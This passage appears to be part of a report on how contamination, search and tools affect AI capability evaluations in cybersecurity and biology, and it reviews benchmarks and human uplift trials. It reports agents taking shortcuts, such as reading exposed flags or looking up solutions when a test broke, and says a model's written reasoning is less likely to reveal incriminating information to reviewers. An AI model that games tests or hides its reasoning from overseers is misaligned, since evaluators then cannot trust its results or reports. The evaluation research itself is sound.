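Exposed flags, which the agent could read without carrying out the intended attack, accounted for 151 cases, about nine times as many as recall and lookup combined. They result from flaws in how the challenge was built or set up, so a model with no memory of the benchmark could benefit from them just as well. Fixing these cases requires repairing the challenges, because removing every write-up from the training data would directly affect only the nine recalled flags, and blocking the web would affect only the eight that were looked up.

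Nine is probably an underestimate. A trace reveals recall only if the model produces the flag itself from memory. If a model remembers the method from a write-up and carries it out, the trace looks the same as one from a model that worked out the method unaided. All four benchmarks are public, so some of the 770 attacks may have relied on remembered methods. A model that relies on them can still run the attack, but it might not find a way into a system that nobody has written about.

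Two cases that Milner and colleagues describe suggest that agents sometimes recall or look up answers because the test is broken. In one, the agent could not download the file it needed, remarked that the challenge was well known, and gave the flag anyway. In the other, the agent could not connect to its target, so it found the solution in the organisers' public records. Both agents might have attempted the real attack if the tests had been working.

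Counting only the flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed the models' order, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new scores. In *CTFusion*, by contrast, the order held up, so it would be unwise to assume that shortcuts always help every model equally.

Deleting the bad challenges would only partly solve the problem, because about 40% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved had some solutions with a visible attack and some without. The researchers also tried a simpler check, which classified each solution by the command that first produced the flag. It was almost useless, marking 28% of the real attacks and 29% of the unsupported solutions as suspicious, because a command used for careful analysis in one attempt can reveal an exposed flag by luck in another.

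### Software flaws discovered after training

Evaluators can rule out a remembered solution by using tasks whose solutions did not exist when the model was trained. After an older test produced a suspiciously good result, OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

The older test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to build a working attack on the unrepaired version. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, previously published flaw in the same old version and exploited that one instead.

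Although the test was open-book, the model still relied on recall for the decisive step. Such recall has some value to an attacker because many computers run outdated software. But the test was meant to measure whether the model can turn a new flaw into an attack, and recall isn't evidence of that.

OpenAI therefore made a newer version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it contains 20 high-severity flaws in the same software. All of them became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. The model's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the results alongside those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

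| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 older flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| Newer version, 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Contamination probably explains some of the 61-point difference between Astra's two scores, but the published scores don't show how much. The two tests may be scored differently. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an attack and combines the results of five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of complete success, meaning that the model could run arbitrary code on the target. The newer flaws may also be harder.

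Comparing the two models on the newer set is more informative. Astra scored seven times as high as Sol, and it cannot have done so by remembering published solutions to those flaws. During the test, it also discovered and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. When specialists tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found more unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol could not produce a working attack of critical severity on any of the widely used, well-protected programs in a similar trial.

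Recall surely contributed to Astra's results, because the model was trained on a great deal of text about how browsers work and how people have attacked them, and it would probably have made no progress without that knowledge. But no answer existed for it to recall, so it must have combined general knowledge with what it observed in the software. On current evidence, recalled answers explain part of the scores on old public tests but can't explain the strongest results on new flaws.

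### Unpublished biology

Biology has no equivalent of the flag, and a question-and-answer test leaves no trace of an attack to inspect, so developers instead rely on material that has never been online.

One example is TroubleshootingBench, for which OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps. They then wrote three questions per protocol, each describing the result of a realistic mistake and asking what had gone wrong. The test has 52 protocols and 156 questions, and the model has to write a short answer rather than choose from a list.

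Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI set its threshold for concern at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. OpenAI thinks the test may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it.

OpenAI also tested models on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, with 108 questions based on published protocols. If models did well mainly because they had memorised protocols, they should compare better with experts on this test than on the unpublished TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI found the opposite. Sol scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, below a threshold of 54% based on the scores of 19 scientists. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different experts and questions, and ProtocolQA's errors are more glaring, which may have made them easier for people to spot.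 Still, the result counts against the idea that TroubleshootingBench scores reflect remembered protocols.

Using an unpublished protocol and keeping the questions private prevents a model from recalling the answer, but the model still has to recall what each reagent does and how a method usually fails. It may have learned this from scattered papers and forum posts, as SecureBio suggests for the Virology Capabilities Test.

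Bio-Probe, another OpenAI test, asks about experiments whose results are still unpublished. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test. OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics, who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The aim is to find out whether a model could help researchers choose which ideas to test.

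The model could not have read these results anywhere, although related papers might make some of them easy to guess. The main weakness is that the test has only 21 results, so a few lucky guesses could make a model look good at prediction. If most of the hypotheses turned out to be right, a model could also do well by predicting that all of them would. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it is best read that way.

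OpenAI has also used larger sets of unpublished measurements. In one test, the model receives laboratory results for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and must predict the effects of the rest. Researchers have studied this protein for years, so OpenAI left the best-known mutations out of the part it scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.40 on a measure of how well its predictions fitted the results, against a threshold of 0.60. Astra also missed the thresholds on two other tests built from unpublished experiments. It is above the expert threshold at diagnosing failed experiments but well short of OpenAI's thresholds for predicting new results. This may be partly because it had nothing to recall, but predicting measurements is also a very different task from explaining a mistake.

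A test can reveal part of the answer even when its data is private and has not leaked. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to identify which proteins in groups of five bind to a target. The number of correct proteins was supposed to be hidden, but some development versions inferred from a variable name in the test software that there was exactly one. Astra scored 0% on this test, so the hint did not raise its score, but the flaw resembles the exposed flags in capture-the-flag challenges.

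### What the remedies leave open

Keeping questions private is the simplest protection against contamination, but it makes a test harder for outsiders to check, and the questions tend to leak over time. Han and colleagues note that researchers who share a search agent's logs may publish the test questions along with them. Benchmark developers sometimes restrict downloads or insert a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that AI companies can use to recognise the dataset and exclude it from training. Both precautions depend on other people's cooperation. Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies of restricted benchmarks, and some uploaders had removed the canary string.

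Tasks newer than a model's training data offer strong protection against recall for a while. The flaws that OpenAI used from summer 2026 are now public and may be in the training data of later models, so the test will need new flaws each time. This makes results hard to compare over time, because one summer's flaws may not be as hard as the next's.

Live contests have the same problem and some practical ones. If every agent entered separately, AI systems would crowd the scoreboard, but if they shared an account, one agent's success would mark the challenge as solved for all of them. *CTFusion* avoids both problems by placing a program between the agents and the contest. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge. It can't rerun the contest, though, and Lee and colleagues had too little time for enough repeat runs to calculate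 reliable margins of error.

Blocking websites prevents search-time contamination only from sites that somebody has thought to block. Restricting an agent to reputable sources isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues found no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions with Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles. They recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it may understate what a model can do with ordinary search, since an attacker would have the whole web. It also does not address contamination from training. Even with a closed collection, search records can be misleading because a model may look up an answer it already remembers, as *LiveBrowseComp* found.

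Trace review covers the widest range of shortcuts, but it requires a trace, and many commercial research agents give the user only a summary and a list of links. Reviewers also depend on the model's written reasoning, which may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a model remembered a solution and carried out the attack without mentioning the memory, a reviewer would have no reason to doubt that it had solved the challenge itself.

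## What changes when a model is given documents or tools?

Asking a model the same questions with and without a text shows how much the text adds to what the model can recall. The comparison is harder to interpret when the model has to find the text itself, and harder still when it also has to write and run software.

### The same questions with and without an abstract

O'Brien and colleagues ran a clean version of this test on their filtered and unfiltered models, using the 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from paper abstracts. The abstracts came from a collection that WMDP's developers had identified as containing proxy knowledge. Claude was told to write questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it.

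The models had 6.9 billion parameters each and differed only in their training data, so any difference in their scores should come from the filtering. The paper shows the results in a chart and does not state percentages. In their summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that the filtered model performed at nearly random chance closed-book. With the abstract, it did much better, nearly matching the ordinary model.

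The closed-book result also helps rule out shortcuts. A filtered model can use cues in the wording of answer options, as its score on the guessable WMDP questions showed. If Claude's questions had contained many such cues, the filtered models should have scored well above chance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained in the open-book setting because a model does best when it can combine what it has stored with what it is reading. This explanation is plausible and fits what Gu and colleagues found with nanochat.

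The test is less informative about reasoning. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so a model only had to find a stated fact and match it to an option. In the dishwasher example, this is like asking what an error code means with the manual open to the page that lists the codes. A model could do that well and still be poor at diagnosing a fault from the manual, a service bulletin and a sensor reading. O'Brien and colleagues compare their open-book condition to a search system that always returns the right page, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it, but real searches rarely work that well.

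The closed-book half of the test probably overstates how well filtering works. The researchers used the same collection of papers to compile the filter's list of blocked terms and to train its classifier, so the filter was especially likely to catch text on the subjects of these 1,000 questions. A filtered model might recall more about a hazardous subject that the collection covers poorly.

The paired test therefore shows that a model can use a stated fact it never learned, but it does not show whether a filtered model with little background in the subject could work through several difficult papers.

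### Failing with the answer in view

The researchers also tested filtered models with added circuit breaking, a kind of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. These models had trouble answering correctly even when given the abstract.

Missing knowledge can't explain that failure, because the prompt contained the answer. General damage to the models is also unlikely, because circuit breaking had only minor effects on their scores on general tests, including one that requires following a whole passage to predict its last word. The most likely explanation is that circuit breaking acts on the subject matter, wherever the information comes from, while filtering acts only on what the model can recall.

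A model may score low on an open-book test because it lacks the background to understand the document, or because something prevents it from using what it has understood. In the second case, the model may still have the ability. None of the models O'Brien and colleagues tested kept its low score when they combined the abstracts with further training on the subject.

Circuit breaking also has a drawback that filtering avoids. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could supply sensitive documents only to vetted users, which would make the model useful to them. If the company had also used circuit breaking, the documents would be of little use to those users.

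### When the model has to find the documents

In most real tasks, the model has to find the right abstract itself, which depends on what it searches for and what the search engine returns. If it then gives a wrong answer, either the model or the search engine could be at fault. An evaluator who uses the live web can't easily tell which, and can't repeat the test later under the same conditions, because pages and search rankings change.

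In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They started with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts. OpenAI's o3 received each question and its answer and looked for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and adding missing ones, after which 830 questions remained. The researchers also added distracting pages, which would turn up in a search on parts of a question but don't contain the evidence. An average question has about six supporting documents and 76 distracting ones.

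Because the collection was fixed, the researchers could vary the search engine while keeping everything else the same. They compared an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and a newer one that ranks them by similarity of meaning. They also asked the questions without search.

| Model | No search | Word matching | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
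| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |

These models are from 2025, so their scores are dated, but the evidence about where scores come from is more durable. A better search engine alone more than doubled Claude Opus 4's score. An evaluator who tests a dangerous capability with a mediocre search tool could therefore badly underestimate what the same model would do with a good one. The way a tool displays its results also matters. The search tool normally showed only the opening of each document, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open documents in full.

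Chen and colleagues also skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly. Human reviewers judged that the documents contained the answers to the remaining 6.5%, so those errors were failures of reasoning. GPT-4.1's main obstacle had been finding the evidence, since even with the better search engine it retrieved only 37% of the supporting documents.

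A model that could recall about 4% of the answers thus reached 93.5% when it had the right documents, and it needed several documents per question. This extends the lesson of the paired test, with two reservations. Each document typically confirms one clue, such as whether a paper's co-author holds a doctorate, so combining them is closer to checking items off a list than to solving a scientific problem. GPT-4.1 also had ordinary background knowledge of the subjects, which a filtered model would lack.

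The design can also separate searching from reading. Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both recalled very few answers (2.4% and 3.1%) and retrieved about half of the supporting documents. But gpt-oss-120B answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, while Opus 4 answered 36.1%. Since their recall and retrieval were similar, most of that difference probably came from how they used the evidence.

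It is harder to tell how much of GPT-5's score comes from recall, because the model could already answer a quarter of the questions without searching. Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 had been trained on BrowseComp. *BrowseComp-Plus* is also an imperfect substitute for the web, because its collection was assembled around the questions, which makes the evidence easier to find. GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it used Google instead.

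### Searching for what the model already knows

A fixed document collection lets evaluators see which documents an agent found, but the agent may not have needed them. *LiveBrowseComp* found that models often use search to check an answer they already have in mind. The results for two of its models show how well a search score can hide this.

| Test | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
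| BrowseComp without tools, right in at least one of four attempts | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| BrowseComp with search, average attempt | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| LiveBrowseComp with search, average attempt | 28.0% | 38.3% |

The top row suggests that MiniMax owed much more of its score to recall than DeepSeek did, although the two models look equally good at searching in the middle row alone. If these had been hazardous facts, filtering the training data would probably have lowered MiniMax's score more, while restricting search would have lowered DeepSeek's more.

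The bottom row comes from a new set of 335 questions that the researchers built to make recall nearly useless. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they assembled the set. They took the facts from six continuously updated databases, covering subjects such as films, sports results, earthquakes and software flaws, and left out anything that had received wide attention. Reviewers then searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded the question if they found any.

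The precautions worked, since every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. MiniMax, which had recalled the most on BrowseComp among the six models that took the no-tools test, came last.

The new questions were about as hard as the BrowseComp ones for people using ordinary web search, who spent at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, and took similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the loss of recall, rather than harder questions, caused most of the drop. It isn't conclusive, because recent and obscure pages may cause more trouble for an agent's page-reading software than for a person with a browser.

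Search counts show a similar pattern. On BrowseComp, agents answered a noticeable cluster of questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. On the new set, that cluster largely disappeared and the agents searched for longer.

The paper goes further and concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on new facts, which seems too strong. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new set was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only eleven models, that difference could be due to chance, and 0.74 is still a fairly strong correlation. BrowseComp predicts how models rank on the new set much better than it predicts their scores.

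Chen's group sees closed-book success as a possible sign that models trained on the benchmark, while LiveBrowseComp argues that wide general knowledge is enough to produce it. A closed-book score can't distinguish between these explanations, but only general knowledge would help a user outside the test.

Besides problems with recall, agents in a long search can fail to use evidence they have already retrieved. In the four models examined, after an agent retrieved a document that supported the right answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some agents may have used it later, so the true figure could be higher. By contrast, GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when it received only the supporting documents. Models seem to read evidence well when they receive it alone, but to overlook much of it when it appears among other search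 results.

### Could people have searched for themselves?

These results bear on O'Brien and colleagues' argument that a model with a search tool adds little because people can search for themselves. The argument is convincing for facts stated in the abstract of an easily found paper, because the test's questions were designed to be trivial for anyone who has the abstract.

The claim that a search tool gives a person everything it gives an agent is less convincing when the search is difficult. On the new LiveBrowseComp questions, the best agent averaged 43.2%, while people who were prepared to spend two hours on a question solved 31%. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had discarded every question that any of three annotators solved within half an hour. Even so, the result makes the claim difficult to maintain.

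None of this measures uplift, since nobody tested people who had an agent to help them. The topics were also films and football rather than hazardous biology, where a person may need training just to recognise a useful page. That need for training could make an agent's help more valuable, or could leave a novice unable to tell when the agent has made a mistake.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

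Some biological tests require more than answering a question. In ReproBAIT, an agent receives published papers describing an AI tool for biology and has to reproduce the tool on its own, which means understanding the method, writing the software and getting it to work. SecureBio tested a "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has no biological safeguards and which OpenAI did not release, and reports scores between 77.9% and 106.6% across tasks.

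Some scores are above 100% because, SecureBio explains, the model exceeded published baselines in some cases. The scale therefore appears to compare the agent's tool with the original, so that 100% means matching it. In a hypothetical example, if a published tool made correct predictions 80% of the time and the agent's version did so 84% of the time, the agent would score 105%. On this reading, the score of 77.9% on the agent's weakest task means that it produced a working tool that fell about a fifth short of the original, not that it completed 77.9% of the steps.

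ReproBAIT requires much more than the questions O'Brien and colleagues used. A paper usually leaves out details that its authors took for granted, so the agent has to fill them in and then notice when its software isn't working properly. The papers are provided material, running the software is tool use, and knowing how people normally build such software is recall.

The score can't show how much each of these contributed. Researchers often publish the code for their tools, and a model that saw the code in training could be remembering part of the solution rather than working it out from the paper. Scores above 100% are some evidence against this, because an agent that merely reproduced the original code should do about as well as the original. But they don't prove that the agent had a good idea of its own, since it may have used a standard technique that became available only after the paper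 came out.

If agents can do this reliably, keeping a biological tool off the internet offers less protection than it used to, at least when the paper and the necessary data are public. Removing biology from a model's training data might not help much either, since the paper supplies the tool-specific part. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models on ReproBAIT would test this directly, but the models O'Brien and colleagues trained are too small for such work and were never trained to act as agents.

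GPT-5.5 beat the experts on the question-and-answer tests, but SecureBio described its performance on agentic tasks as strong but "less conclusive". *ABC-Bench*, another set of biosecurity tests for agents, starts from the premise that a model may give accurate scientific information without being able to complete a complex task from start to finish.

### Raw data, new methods and a simulated laboratory

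OpenAI has recently added tests of other parts of scientific work. Of these, BioBasicsBench comes closest to testing pure reasoning over provided material. The company introduced it in November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. Its 100 routine tasks require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests based on figures from scientific papers may miss.

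Testing a model on raw data is a useful corrective to the paired test. A paper's abstract states its conclusion, and researchers choose its figures because they show the result clearly, whereas nobody has yet interpreted the raw data. The model still needs to recall what a normal result looks like, so the test doesn't exclude recall, but there may be no stated conclusion for it to find and copy.

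EUREKA-Bench goes further by testing whether a model can develop and implement new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as predicting what enzymes do and how stable proteins are. OpenAI, quoted by Turner, describes the test as internal and exploratory. OpenAI tests this ability because open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are difficult to anticipate.

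OpenAI scores each method separately for accuracy and novelty, and both scores are necessary. A model could make accurate predictions by recalling a standard method, or it could produce a method that nobody has tried because it doesn't work. Only a method that scores well on both suggests that the model has done more than repeat what it learned. Accuracy is easier to establish, because OpenAI can check predictions against results it has withheld from the model. Novelty depends on the grader's knowledge of the field, so a method recalled from an obscure paper would look new to a grader who hadn't come across it.

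GPT-6.2 Astra looked less impressive in another exercise, which tested its creativity. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a railfree version would come up with sensitive, non-public ideas about biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Turner quotes the verdict that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

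The same model far outscores virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model can evidently know a lot about a subject and still be poor at combining that knowledge in new ways. But two experts are a small panel, and minimal prompts are a weak test of what a model can do. The experts' verdict is better evidence of what a novice would get by asking vague questions than of what a specialist could get by working with the model for several weeks.

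In the broadest of the new tests, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out without further guidance once a run had started. The task was to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones, and to design a two-stage assessment to check the findings. In a real laboratory this would take several weeks. The model had to plan the experiments, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, interpret the data and recover from mistakes.

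The design tests whether the model can recover from its mistakes. Unlike in a Virology Capabilities Test question, the model has to notice for itself that something has gone wrong, and a mistake it misses early on could spoil everything that follows. If a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct errors, it will complete the project 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A model that answers individual questions very well could therefore fail at most long projects unless it is also good at catching its own errors.

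A simulation can only include difficulties that its designers thought of and knew how to represent. It can test whether the model chooses a sensible next step, but not whether a person could carry out that step by hand, which is where tacit knowledge matters most. Sequitur's simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility with support resources that the model could use, which fits a well-funded organisation much better than a beginner working alone. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on the test would indicate a worrying degree of uplift.

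## What do trials with people show about the source of uplift?

Two biology trials published in February 2026 measured uplift by comparing novices who had AI models with an internet-only control group, made up of novices who had ordinary web access and no model.

### What the control subtracts

The control takes out the help that people could have found by searching, much as giving everyone the manual did in the dishwasher example.

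The remaining uplift could come from the model's recall, its reasoning over a photograph or measurement the person supplied, or its searches. The model may also have answered routine questions quickly, leaving the person more time to practise. Each of these raises the model group's success rate, so we can't tell from the difference between the groups which of them caused it.

People also search less when they have a model, as participants did in the larger of the two trials. Uplift is therefore what the person gains from the model minus what they would have gained from the searches they skipped. It can be negative if the model's advice is worse than the web page it replaces.

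It is also getting harder to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that AI writes some of the pages they find. Participants can also use a commercial model outside study sessions. Either would probably improve the control group's results and make uplift look smaller than it is.

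### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the larger trial in the summer of 2025. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological sciences, so many of them knew the subject but were new to the laboratory.

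Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to a group with access to the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The other 76 had only the web. Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results, and banned study outside the sessions. Four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

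Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and they had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded, an uplift of −1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

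The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is decent evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

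The researchers got a more precise estimate by pooling all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up and an extension, in one statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the preregistered main outcome.

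The trial also split four of the tasks into smaller steps. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through the rest. The pattern still suggests that models helped people get started.

### Two tasks, two kinds of help

The results for individual tasks offer a better clue to the source of the help. The largest gain was in a core task, keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. One favourable result among several tasks could be luck, but the model group also finished about six days sooner on average and made fewer attempts.

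On a second core task, participants had to choose components from a supplied set and assemble them. Here the model group did slightly worse, at 16% against 18%, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

The transcripts suggest why. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Growing cells is routine work that people have described many times, so a model could plausibly recall most of it. The assembly task required models to analyse data specific to the trial, and they often did so incorrectly. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the control group, but both groups were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

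How well people used the models may also explain the result. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show what a careful hand movement looks like, but because both groups could watch videos, comparing the groups removes that help from the measured uplift.

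In a 2026 commentary for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors argues that a trial of this kind measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. If people are slow to learn how to use a model, the result may understate what they could do with it later. According to the commentary, AI companies also launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial's result applies to mid-2025 models and to people with four hours of training in how to use them.

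### The assembly task again

Nine months later, SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' transcripts and notebooks and reported their findings in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They concentrated on the assembly task because part of it needs no manual skill. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out from the supplied data which components to use and which method would join them.

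Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them were counted in the original analysis as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as though nearly everyone who requested materials had chosen correctly and most had then failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what people had used in their last attempt, and found that 33 had the right components and 29 of those also had the right method. The other 31 could not have succeeded, however skilled they were at the hands-on work. The success rate at the hands-on step therefore depends heavily on which participants are counted as having had a chance to succeed.

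| Who counts | People | The 12 successes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the model group | 77 | 16% |
| Those who requested materials | 60 | 20% |
| Those who requested the right components, as first coded | 56 | 21% |
| Those who used the right components | 33 | 36% |
| Those who also used the right method | 29 | 41% |

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate could be as high as 41%, but it may be lower because the 29 were not a random sample. People who chose correctly may have been more careful, or better at questioning a model, and the same qualities would help in the lab work. If the other 31 had been just as capable, correct advice would have produced about 25 successes among the 60. If none of those 31 could have done the manual work, there would have been only 12, or 20%. Chance adds more uncertainty, since with 29 people a 95% interval around 41% runs from roughly 26%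 to 59%.

The way participants were coded may also raise the figure. They could try as often as they liked, and the reanalysis classified them by their last attempt. Someone who used the right components, failed at the manual work, and then switched to the wrong components would count as having chosen badly, and the earlier manual failure would be left out of the calculation.

Of the 29 people who had everything right on paper, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed, so the manual work was an obstacle. But more people, 31, had already failed before that stage because of a wrong choice.

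The control group's success rate on this task was about 18%. By a rough calculation, the model group's rate with correct advice could have been between 16%, if the 31 participants had no manual ability, and 32%, if they matched the other 29. Uplift on the task would have been between about −3 and +14 points. The reported result is at the bottom of that range.

The faulty advice concerned data that the participants had in front of them, so the models failed partly at reasoning over provided material. But a model also has to recall which methods exist, and it can only analyse the data a person gives it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models coped much worse with poorly written prompts than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The researchers expect that new trials could find more uplift. That seems likely for the choice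 of components, but another trial would be needed to show how much of the improvement would remain after the manual work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for similar analysis. It says studies should explain how uplift comes about and how different people interact with AI systems, because a single baseline soon goes out of date. For example, the Active Site trial's headline figure could not have shown that half of the people who requested materials made mistakes before the hands-on step.

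### Large gains at a computer

The other trial, by Zhang and colleagues from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, had a very different result. Across eight benchmarks, novices with models were more than three times as accurate as those with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, calls the two trials the most rigorous attempts so far to base assessments of AI biosecurity risk on empirical evidence.

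The gains were large on knowledge tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Novices with models beat the experts' averages on both tests (22.2% and 31.0%), but Zhang and colleagues gave the experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices up to an hour and a half. The extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

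The samples were also small. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered all the knowledge questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who could program, did the longer software and design tasks, usually one each. The 95% interval for the overall odds ratio of 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

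Like the laboratory trial, this one mixed the sources of help. Participants could use several chatbots and Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report. They used Deep Research on 37.5% of the tasks they did with models.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of help mattered. When asked what had been most useful, participants cited explanations of concepts in 35% of responses, finding information in 25%, and error detection in only 12%. But when AI models labelled the participants' written answers, the correction of major errors rose by an estimated 37 percentage points with model access, while independent explanation and research hardly changed. The researchers infer that correcting errors may explain more of the gain.

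That inference is weak. The interval around the 37 points runs from 6 to 67, and only about 17% of participants showed even one major correction while they had access to models. Such corrections seem too rare to account for most of a threefold rise in accuracy. A simpler explanation is that people often copied the models' answers. About 80% of participants asked a model for direct answers, their responses became longer and more like model-written text, and on several tests the models scored higher alone than when a novice used them.

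The best clue to the source of uplift is the long virology problem. Once everyone had the key paper, people with models did no better overall than people without them. They did better on one of the six parts and worse on three. This fits the researchers' suspicion that models had mainly helped novices find information, but besides the flaws already described, this was a single task with 15 participants.

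A software task in the same trial, however, shows that finding the right document can't be the whole explanation for uplift. Participants worked on a design problem with supplied data, and those with models scored 0.778 on average, against 0.167 for those without. The models helped people who already had the material and could program.

### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, so better models don't explain the difference in results. Safeguards don't explain the smaller effect in the laboratory, because that trial ran with the classifiers off. Chance doesn't explain it either, because accuracy at the computer rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is above the upper limit of 2.62 for finishing the laboratory tasks.

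The most important difference is probably what a participant had to do with an answer. At a computer, a novice could paste a question into a chatbot and submit the reply without understanding it. In the laboratory, the novice had to carry out the steps in the reply, see whether they had worked, describe the result to the model and try again.

The questions also differed. Specialists had put the relevant details into the benchmark questions, whereas laboratory participants had to decide what to ask and could get good advice about the wrong problem.

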